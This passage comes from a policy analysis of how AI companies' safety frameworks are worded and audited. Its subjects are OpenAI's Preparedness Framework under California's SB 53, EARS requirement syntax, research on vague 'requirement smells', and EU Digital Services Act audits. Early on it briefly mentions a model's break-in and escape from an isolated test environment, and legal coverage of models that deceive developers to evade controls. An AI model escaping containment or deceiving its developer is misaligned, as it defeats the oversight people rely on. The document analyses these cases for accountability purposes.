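Outside California, attorneys general from 15 states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In an August 4 letter signed by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they faulted the company for not confirming that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

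### Exceptions

An exception releases a company from a duty whose trigger has taken effect. For example, one clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous system. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor released the system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information that supports this claim.

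An auditor can easily check the public acknowledgment. The comparison with the competitor is harder to check because it requires facts about another company's safeguards, which that company may keep secret. The judgment about overall risk is the hardest to check because OpenAI makes it and the framework offers no measure for it.

A release label can serve as an unwritten exception. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, but it did not publish the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental. She said such releases let Google gather feedback, and that it would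 publish the card when the model became generally available. Developers and paying subscribers were already using the model. Google's promise covered public releases and made no exception for experimental ones, so its explanation works only if an experimental release is not a public one.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report when it deploys a new frontier model, whatever the developer calls the release. Giving outsiders access does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an experimental release falls under this exclusion, but the argument would be weak if members of the public were paying for the model.

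After the break-in, KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about it, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it exempts such deception only in tests meant to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, so the exemption might not apply if the escape involved deception of that kind. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

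Exceptions can also be only a few words long. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and for most of them it sorts models into three tiers. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three new breaches of SB 53 because OpenAI had released models since May without publishing any tiers for them. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

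The framework commits OpenAI to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives the company a possible defense. That defense is weaker for loss of control, because the same section states without qualification that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of such harm, and SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it carries out under its framework. An auditor could ask to see the estimate for Astra. The Midas Project noted that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use to assess these models, has no category for loss of control.

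### Amendments

A company can also change its duty by amending its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need state approval and does not have to announce the change in advance. A company could therefore drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can change its plan as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

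The note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card was close to an amendment. In it, OpenAI stated the clause's "intended meaning" and promised to make that meaning explicit in later versions of the framework, explaining that it had only recently noticed the ambiguity. The same system card introduced the first model to trigger the clause, so an auditor who accepts the note has to apply an interpretation that the public could not have read before the release.

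The *Frontier Governance Framework* changed the legal position again, because it does not contain the disputed clause. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that some of the practices in it were more demanding than the law. But if the new document alone is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaching the old clause may now break only a voluntary promise. OpenAI did copy the wording of the Critical threshold almost word for word into the new document's top cybersecurity tier, so the state may one day have to decide what "all severity levels" means.

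Amendments are most suspect when they come shortly before a commitment would bind. On August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It said recent progress called for a broader approach than the current version, one that would better reflect future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models nearing or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached those thresholds.

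The measures OpenAI announced that day were stricter than its earlier practice, and the timing alone does not show that it weakened anything. Other changes across the industry have loosened commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain limits.

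Frameworks have to change as models do, so drafters should allow amendments. They could specify which version applies to each model: "The version in force when testing of a model begins shall govern that model until its release, except where a later version is stricter." The company could still relax its rules, but only for models it had not begun to test.

### Writing the trigger in EARS

Requirements engineers have a simple remedy for unclear triggers, a small set of sentence patterns called the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). Alistair Mavin and his colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce developed it while analyzing airworthiness regulations for a jet engine's control system. The regulations mixed broad objectives, explicit and implied requirements, and guidance. As the engineers extracted and simplified the requirements, they noticed the same few sentence patterns recurring,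 and they published these patterns in 2009.

An EARS sentence states its conditions first, then the actor, then "shall" and the action. A keyword shows what kind of condition it is. The examples here are invented:

| Keyword | Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Always applies | The developer shall log every red-teaming attempt. |
| While | A state that lasts | While staff are using an unreleased model, the developer shall monitor its actions. |
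| When | An event | When a model passes a danger threshold, the head of testing shall notify the board. |
| Where | A feature that only some products have | Where a model can browse the internet, the developer shall test it for hacking. |
| If … then | An unwanted situation | If monitoring fails, then the developer shall suspend the model. |

Writers can combine the patterns, as in "While …, when …, the developer shall …". In EARS, "where" must introduce a feature that a product either has or lacks. "Where appropriate" does not, so a drafter following EARS would have to replace it with a real condition.

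Mavin and his colleagues reported that rewriting the requirements reduced common faults such as ambiguity, omission, wordiness and untestability. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one regulatory document and the method's inventors did the rewriting. Their subject was also easier than a safety framework, because sensors can detect whether an engine is running, whereas OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

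Applied to the clause in the Preparedness Framework, EARS would have forced OpenAI to choose between the two readings. On the Midas Project's reading the sentence becomes:

> Where a model has High cyber capability, while the model is in large-scale internal deployment, OpenAI shall maintain misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard.

On OpenAI's reading it becomes:

> Where a model has High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, while the model is in large-scale internal deployment, OpenAI shall maintain misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard.

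Only three words separate the sentences, but nobody could mistake one for the other. Either would have ended the argument about what the clause meant. OpenAI's version would still have left an auditor unable to tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it needs a companion for uncertain cases:

> If OpenAI cannot rule out a capability named in a trigger, then OpenAI shall treat the model as having that capability.

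OpenAI already followed this rule when it rated the model High in cybersecurity. If it had also applied the rule to autonomy, missing evidence would have been a reason to add safeguards. OpenAI could then have avoided them only by developing a test good enough to show that the model lacked the capability.

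## Quality words: adequate, appropriate, sufficient

Even when a clear trigger establishes that a duty applies, how much the company must do often depends on a quality word such as "adequate". The obligation "Where a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI shall maintain adequate safeguards" has a clear trigger, a firm verb and a named actor, but an auditor could not tell which safeguards would be too weak.

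Clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC Directives allows only requirements that can be verified, and bans phrases such as "of adequate strength". It also bars drafters from specifying a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time", and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test.

The rule suits safety frameworks in one respect, because a company's assurance that its own safeguards are sufficient is much like a manufacturer's guarantee. But the rule also requires drafters to leave out anything nobody can test, so a framework that followed it strictly would omit the dangers that are hardest to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so under the rule it could have promised nothing about that danger.

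For complex products, the Directives suggest that a standard can require the supplier to list performance data instead of meeting a full set of fixed values. SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish thresholds and safeguards that they choose themselves. ISO/IEC consider this approach unacceptable for health and safety requirements.

The Directives ban quality words but also use them, including "reasonably short" and, more than once, "as far as possible". These phrases probably do little harm there, because they guide committees of experts who want a usable standard. The same phrases may do more harm in a document that a company writes about its own duties.

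### Quality words in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks of twelve AI companies and quotes the wording its judgments are based on. The company phrases below come from the versions examined in the paper. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Anthropic, for example, released a new version in February 2026. The last row comes from the EU's AI Act.

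| Document | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Has "implemented appropriate information security standards" | Which standards |
| G42 | Will seek outside advice on its tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate" | Who decides, and on what grounds |
| Google DeepMind | Safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary" | What would make an update necessary |
| Meta | Will reduce risk to "moderate levels" | What counts as moderate |
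| Anthropic | Will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | How soon, and how low |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | What level is adequate |

When a statute requires "adequate" protection, a regulator or court can eventually decide what that means. But a company that promises "appropriate" security in its own framework may expect to define the word itself, much as online platforms have defined "timely" in audits under EU law.

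Some companies have replaced measurable wording with quality words. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger threshold as a model that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The old threshold was not quite firm because of the "e.g.", but an auditor could at least start from a number and a period.

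### How engineers search for suspect words

Engineers have listed wording that tends to cause this kind of trouble. The best-known list is in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) turns the standard's criteria into nine "requirements smells", which are signs at particular places in the text that a requirement may be defective. The term comes from programming, where a "code smell" is a visible sign of possibly bad code.

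| Smell | Example | Why it is suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly" | People judge it differently |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "almost always", "significant" | They have no clear boundary |
| Loopholes | "as far as possible" | The reader decides how far to comply |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | "sufficient" accuracy | Nobody has stated how much is enough |
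| Superlatives | the "highest" resolution | They imply a comparison with everything else |
| Comparatives | "more exact" information | The thing on the other side of the comparison may change |
| Negative statements | "must not sign off users" | They leave open what should happen instead |
| Vague pronouns | "which" after two nouns | They could refer to either noun |
| Incomplete references | A white paper with no location | The reader cannot look it up |

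The clause about "adequate red-teaming" has at least three of these smells. "Where appropriate" is a loophole, "adequate" is open-ended, and "significant" is an ambiguous adjective.

Femmer and colleagues built a tool, Smella, that marks smells in a document much as a spell checker marks misspellings. It splits the text into separate requirements, identifies each word's grammatical role and reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "was" and "are" both become "be". It then searches for suspect words from prepared lists. It finds comparatives and superlatives by their endings, and pronouns by their grammatical role. It does not detect incomplete references.

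They ran Smella on German-language requirements from the carmaker Daimler, the chemical company Wacker and the web developer TechDivision, and on 51 documents by university students. It flagged over 11,000 passages in more than 250,000 words, about 44 per 1,000 words. More than half were pronouns. Loopholes accounted for about four flags per 1,000 words and open-ended terms for about one.

The researchers inspected 616 flags by hand to measure precision, the share of flags that were correct. Precision was 96% for subjective language and between 70% and 81% for loopholes, open-ended terms and ambiguous adjectives. It was about half for comparatives and superlatives, and between a quarter and a third for negative statements and pronouns. The average across the eight smells was 59%. Many false alarms came from conditions such as "if the system takes more than 1 second to respond", where "more"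 introduces an exact threshold.

Smella's recall, the share of real smells it found, averaged 82%. The researchers did not count a smell as missed if the word was absent from Smella's lists, because users could add words. A drafter who relied on the lists as they stood would therefore miss more smells than this figure suggests.

### From suspect words to a testability score

Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa (2024), in *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells*, went further and turned smells into a score between 0 and 1. They merged loopholes with open-ended terms and added two new types: uncertain verbs such as "may", and words that have different meanings in different fields. Their score has two steps:

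> clarity = 1 − (suspect words ÷ all words)^(1 ÷ number of types of smell)
>
> testability = clarity ÷ (1 + α)^(number of sentences − 1)

A requirement with no suspect words has a clarity of 1. The factor α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, penalizes each sentence after the first. It is larger for systems where mistakes can kill people, such as train controls.

The example clause has 19 words, counting "red-teaming" as one. Four of them are suspect: "adequate", "appropriate", "significant" and "may". These four words belong to three types, because "adequate" and "appropriate" are both non-verifiable terms. Clarity is therefore 1 − (4 ÷ 19)^(1/3), or about 0.41. Testability is also 0.41 because the clause is a single sentence.

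Changing the clause shows what the formula rewards:

| Version | Words | Suspect words | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original clause | 19 | 4 | 0.41 |
| The original clause plus 19 harmless words | 38 | 4 | 0.53 |
| "The developer shall red-team each model before deployment." | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same sentence, followed by "The developer shall log every attack." | 14 | 0 | 0.62 |

The last row uses an α of 0.61, the lower of two values that Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa calculated for a train control system. Padding the clause raises its score. Deleting every quality word gives the clause a perfect score, but five minutes of red-teaming would then satisfy the duty. Adding a logging duty lowers the score, even though an auditor needs the log. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa recommend an α of 0 when later sentences merely complete the first, but their method of calculating α does not check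 whether the later sentences do this.

The test covered 985 English requirements from six projects, including a railway radio standard and a password manager. Students and industry experts labeled the smells and found at least one in 72% of the requirements, though only about 5% of the words were suspect. The automatic scores differed by an average of 0.12 or less from reference scores, which came from applying the same formula to the human labels. This result therefore shows how well the tool finds smells, but not whether the formula measures testability.

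In a more convincing, separate check, three experienced engineers rated 21 requirements from each project for how easily someone could design a test for them. Their ranking closely matched the formula's, with a correlation of 0.93 out of a possible 1. In the weakest project, the correlation was only 0.54.

The tool did much worse on non-verifiable terms, the words that matter most for safety frameworks. Only 26% of the terms it flagged were really non-verifiable, and it found only 30% of those that were. One reason may be its word list, which labels "another" and "include" as non-verifiable. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa built the list by comparing how Wikipedia articles on different subjects use common words.

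A drafter could use such a tool to find words to recheck. A regulator should not use the score as a pass mark, because companies could raise it by removing the standard from a duty.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Human experts can notice missing content that a word list would not reveal. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

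The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate and check whether it has kept its commitments.

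A company could lose points in the overall scores for having no risk officer or internal audit, as well as for vagueness, so the criteria on measurable thresholds are a better guide to how precise the frameworks are. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would count as dangerous. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a meaningful increase in what an attacker could do). No company scored above 10% for putting numbers on its safeguards against misuse.

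The 54% figure suggests that companies could improve their frameworks without inventing anything. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious wording easier to adopt.

Expert scoring also has problems, because its scale relies on quality words. A criterion earns 50% if a company addressed it "moderately" with "decent information", but 25% if it addressed it "partially". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about where the boundary lies. They discussed their own scores until few disagreements remained, which does not show that other experts would independently give the same scores.

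The researchers also scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A danger threshold could earn a high score even if the company had set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

Other evaluators have reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus on the frameworks, since other ratings also count safety research and reports on individual models. That is plausible, but it makes a low framework score weak evidence that the company is careless.

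Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the sentence in dispute. This makes the scores easier to check than most of the promises being scored.

### Most flagged words are harmless

Industry studies suggest that engineers worry too much about vague words, which engineers in the car industry call "weak words". In *The myth of bad passive voice and weak words*, Krisch and Houdek (2015) showed automatically flagged words to practitioners in that industry. Femmer and colleagues report that, on average, only 12% of the flags were correct.

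A follow-up project at Daimler helps explain why. In *A Lexical Resource for the Identification of “Weak Words”* (2016), Krisch, Dick and colleagues looked at the words around each weak word. "A long cycle" is vague, but "a long cycle of 3 seconds" is not, because the number gives the length. About 15 of the words they analyzed never caused a problem of interpretation in their collection of specifications.

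Krisch and colleagues tested their rules on 86 uses of "adequate" and "adequately" in English specifications. They did not publish how many were problematic, but their accuracy figures imply about 40, or a little under half. A drafter who finds "adequate" in a safety duty therefore has good reason to check whether the words next to it explain what counts as adequate. The phrase "adequate red-teaming" includes no such explanation.

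Femmer and colleagues found more support for the tool's flags when they discussed 20 of them with two practitioners at TechDivision, who considered 65% of the flags relevant and would have acted on half of them. But the researchers had already removed the tool's mistakes and chosen examples of every smell, so the share among all flags would have been lower.

Even a very ambiguous document may do less damage than engineers expect. De Bruijn and Dekkers, in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010), studied a data-processing system that took about 21 person-years to build. Three independent tests confirmed that its requirements were highly ambiguous. But when they traced the causes of a selection of the project's main problems, only one came from ambiguous requirements. The study shows that one project coped with ambiguity, but it doesn't establish that most projects do.

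*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), a survey of German companies, supports the same conclusion. The critical problems respondents named most often were incomplete or hidden requirements and goals that kept changing. On average, respondents were neutral about whether unclear requirements for qualities such as speed or security were a problem. According to Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, evidence that the quality of requirements affects later work is scarce and often superficial.

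### Asking a colleague and asking the audited company

People who build software together can easily ask each other what an unclear word means. Practitioners at TechDivision remembered long discussions about some of the flagged requirements, but the work went ahead afterwards. They wanted to stop using "should" for things the software had to do, but saw little urgency because their developers understood it as an instruction and their requirements had never mattered legally. Practitioners at Daimler and Wacker took the question of what was legally binding more seriously.

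An auditor can also ask a company what it meant by "adequate", but the company may save money and release its model sooner by reading its own promise narrowly, whereas a developer who misreads a colleague's requirement will probably have to redo the work. If the company explains in June that "adequate" meant two weeks of testing by five employees, the auditor cannot tell whether it had that meaning in mind when it made the promise in February or worked backward from what it had done.

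For this reason, the software studies may understate the danger of quality words in safety duties, but they are still relevant evidence. Car specifications also pass between companies with conflicting interests, and most weak words in them caused no trouble. However, carmakers can test the finished part, and their suppliers probably want another order. An AI auditor usually lacks these advantages.

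The incentive to stay vague is also sometimes weaker than it looks. After an accident, a court or regulator could decide with hindsight that a company's testing was not "adequate", but a company that had promised 1,000 attempts and made them could point to its log. A company may also write "appropriate" because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Stelling and colleagues accept that such flexibility may be pragmatic, but point out that it limits what outsiders can check.

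xAI's framework shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. A draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, or it may have wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing them. Without a published explanation, an outsider can't tell which.

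### Four replacements for a quality word

A drafter has four ways to replace a quality word in a duty. The examples below are invented, and all of them replace "adequate" in "adequate red-teaming".

| Replacement | Example | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | "Fewer than 1% of the attacks in the test set shall succeed." | The number of attacks and successes |
| Fixed procedure | "Two biosecurity specialists shall each attack the model for ten working days." | Qualifications, timesheets and logs |
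| Named comparator | "No type of attack shall succeed more often than it did against the previous model." | Results for both models |
| Named decider | "The head of model testing shall decide whether the testing was enough and record the reasons before release." | A signed and dated record |

**A measured threshold** is the clearest way to define a word like "adequate". Engineers use the term "fit criterion" for a measurement and threshold attached to a requirement. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar limit for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and found no company that had set one.

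A numerical limit requires somebody to develop a test that tracks the danger, and ISO/IEC warn that performance requirements can lead to complicated, expensive and lengthy testing. The number can also mislead. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. xAI's framework refers to precise numbers, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but an auditor could count these only after a disaster. To apply that limit before a release, xAI would have to state how likely such a disaster is.

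An auditor can verify that a company followed a fixed procedure even when nobody can measure the result. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. An auditor could check the three-month interval with a calendar, but checking the sixfold increase would require an agreed measure of performance.

The drawback is that a company can follow the procedure carefully and learn nothing, or discover a serious danger and release the model anyway. ISO/IEC usually prefer tests of the finished product to requirements about how to make it, but make an exception for products such as pressure vessels, where somebody may have to inspect the manufacturing process. Advanced AI models arguably warrant the same exception, since tests of the finished model can miss dangerous abilities.

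With **a named comparator**, the drafter doesn't have to choose a number. Google DeepMind, for example, ties its security measures to levels published by the research organization RAND. An outside document like this is a good comparator because the company cannot rewrite it.

A competitor makes a bad benchmark. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's model below the threshold without making it any safer. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Comparing a model with the company's previous one has a similar weakness, because the standard would be easy to meet if the previous model was easy to attack. A drafter can limit the problem by citing a dated edition of a document or a fixed set of results, but the obligation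 will eventually go out of date.

**A named decision-maker** suits questions that nobody can yet reduce to a test or procedure. The duty still depends on judgment, but an auditor can establish who made the decision, when they made it and what evidence they had. Google DeepMind made some of this harder to check when it revised its framework. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

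However, the auditor can confirm only that a decision took place, not that it was right. The decider may also answer to the people who want to release the model, and may write the same two sentences of reasons every time. In the March example, the manager's memo already met this standard for external review because it had an author and a reason. Judging whether the reason was good would require an adequacy review.

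Drafters can combine the replacements so that one covers the weakness of another:

> Before each release, two biosecurity specialists from outside the developer shall each attack the model for ten working days and report every success to the head of model testing. If any attack succeeds, the head of model testing shall decide whether to delay the release and shall record the reasons before the release date.

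The developer could still make a bad decision under this clause, but it could no longer defend nine pages of internal testing as "adequate". A reviewer who disagreed would have the specialists' results and the stated reasons to argue with.

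## Who decides what a vague term means during an audit

If a drafter leaves a word like "adequate" undefined, somebody has to define it before an auditor can reach a finding. Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, show who tends to define such terms. The DSA contains many of them, and the largest companies must publish their auditors' reports, so outsiders can see how the auditors handled each one.

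These audits will soon cover an AI company. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on August 31, 2026, sets a January 2027 deadline for ChatGPT to meet the law's strictest duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties, which include independent audits, apply to ChatGPT's search function. The audit rules allow a year after the deadline for the first report, so OpenAI's should be ready by about January 2028.

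### What EU law asks of the auditor

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of all platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers duties ranging from publishing contact details to reducing risks to society, as well as any voluntary codes the company has joined. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the company hires and pays the auditor, but the auditor must be free of conflicts of interest and have access to the company's data and premises.

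The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audit works:

1. The company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.
2. The auditor defines audit criteria "on the basis of" this information and decides how large a deviation would matter.
3. The auditor examines the company's internal controls, analyzes the evidence and runs tests where there are reasonable doubts.
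4. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible.
5. The auditor combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative.

The regulation bars the company from influencing the auditor's choice of methods, but it also has the auditor start from the company's benchmarks. Suppose a platform must answer complaints "without undue delay", defines that as ten days and always meets that limit, but the auditor thinks ten days is too long. According to the regulation's introductory text, an auditor who finds a company compliant by its own benchmarks, but has remarks on those benchmarks, should conclude "positive with comments". The platform would pass, and the auditor's objection would appear as a comment.

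Holznagel rejects this approach in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. He argues that a company's benchmarks can supply compatible metrics but can't determine what the law means, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the company's interpretation of it. He concedes that the delegated regulation is somewhat ambiguous. His reading fits Article 37 better, but a cautious auditor can cite the introductory text to defend accepting whatever the company proposes.

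### Meta's 72 hours

The accounting firm EY audited Facebook for the first round of reports, published in late 2024. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In the report, EY made Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of the law and added Meta's definition where Meta had one. Holznagel found no instance of EY interpreting the law itself or calling one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

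Meta defined "timely" and "without undue delay" as 72 hours for the DSA's article on users' complaints. It did not define "without undue delay" for reports from trusted flaggers, the expert organizations whose reports platforms must handle first. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block within a particular region. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

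Auditors can verify a 72-hour limit, and regulators and users can object to it now that it is published rather than an internal rule. But the audit does not establish that 72 hours is fast enough, because Meta chose the limit and EY checked whether Meta met it.

Other platforms defined the same words differently. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the audits of recommender systems, the software that selects which posts or videos a user sees. A platform that offers several versions of its recommender system must let users switch between them through a control that is "directly and easily accessible".

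| Platform | Auditor | Platform's definition of "directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" |
| Snapchat | EY | Available to all users |
| Pinterest | EY | First shown in a pop-up, and reachable with one click |
| TikTok | KPMG | Redacted from the public report |

A control five menus deep would satisfy Snapchat's definition if every user had it, but it would fail Pinterest's. EY audited both platforms in the same year and accepted a different standard from each, so the difference cannot come from a disagreement between audit firms.

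EY's tests also differed. For YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Pinterest, it examined documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the system. Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust because it looked at outcomes. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistencies in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It notes that the DSA sets no specific threshold for sufficient evidence, but warns that too much standardization could leave auditors unable to adapt to different platforms.

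An undefined term can also hide a possible violation. Very large platforms must offer at least one recommender system that does not use profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of that option. EY didn't mention the problem, and Holznagel suggests this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

### Two audits of X

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit and the accounting firm BDO for its second. The change lets readers compare how two auditors approached the same company, although they examined different periods.

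Under Article 14(1) of the DSA, a platform's terms and conditions must use "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". To assess this, the auditor FTI applied specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark. Such tests are crude, because a text can have short words and sentences and still confuse its readers. But another auditor could repeat them on the same text and get the same scores, which would not be possible if the only criterion were "user-friendly".

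BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". For Article 14(1), BDO questioned X, inspected the terms of service and found the language clear. It describes no readability test. BDO headed its conclusion "Positive" but then wrote that X "partially complied" with the duty. It gives no explanation or recommendations, so "partially" may be a slip.

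X's definitions clarify some vague terms more than others. Users must be able to communicate "rapidly" with a platform, and X defined this as reviewing a case within 24 hours. X must also enforce its content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' rights. It defined this as acting "in accordance with X's policies". This has some logic, since a platform that applies its written rules consistently is less likely to act arbitrarily. But if those rules imposed a lifetime ban for one rude word, X could enforce the ban and still count as proportionate.

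BDO accepted the definition and gave a positive conclusion. It reports only that it questioned X and inspected X's published rules and terms. It does not report reviewing any individual enforcement decisions, so the report offers little evidence of how X behaved, even under X's own definition.

The auditors also differed on systemic risks, the DSA's term for wide-ranging dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, partly over its duties on these risks. FTI judged X's compliance anyway and reached negative conclusions. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data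 risks but did not produce it.

FTI also criticized X's treatment of its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X had assessed the policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk. FTI could make this judgment about the content of the assessment without a numerical threshold for "systemic risk".

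X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold an opinion. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that had advised auditors not to reach conclusions in many cases where a duty was under investigation. The timing supports Albert's suspicion but does not prove it. The DSA does not require companies to keep the same auditor, and some other EU audit rules require them to change auditors periodically.

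BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the main ones on systemic risk, because it said it had not seen the evidence or criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. EY had given a similar reason for leaving gaps in its audit of Facebook. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip these duties, and that FTI's work shows auditors can assess them. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

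The regulation has no settled label for this situation, so the overall opinions can be misleading. Because of investigations, BDO gave X an overall "negative" opinion even though none of its individual conclusions was negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the same year for the same reason.

### Which duties produced negative conclusions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of reports, covering 23 platforms and search engines. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but its breakdown by duty is useful. These are the results for seven of them:

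| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a contact point for authorities, Article 11(1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the documents behind risk assessments, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Publish yearly figures on content moderation, Article 15(1) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Notify people of decisions on content they reported, without undue delay and with options for redress, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
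| Enforce rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner, Article 14(4) | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
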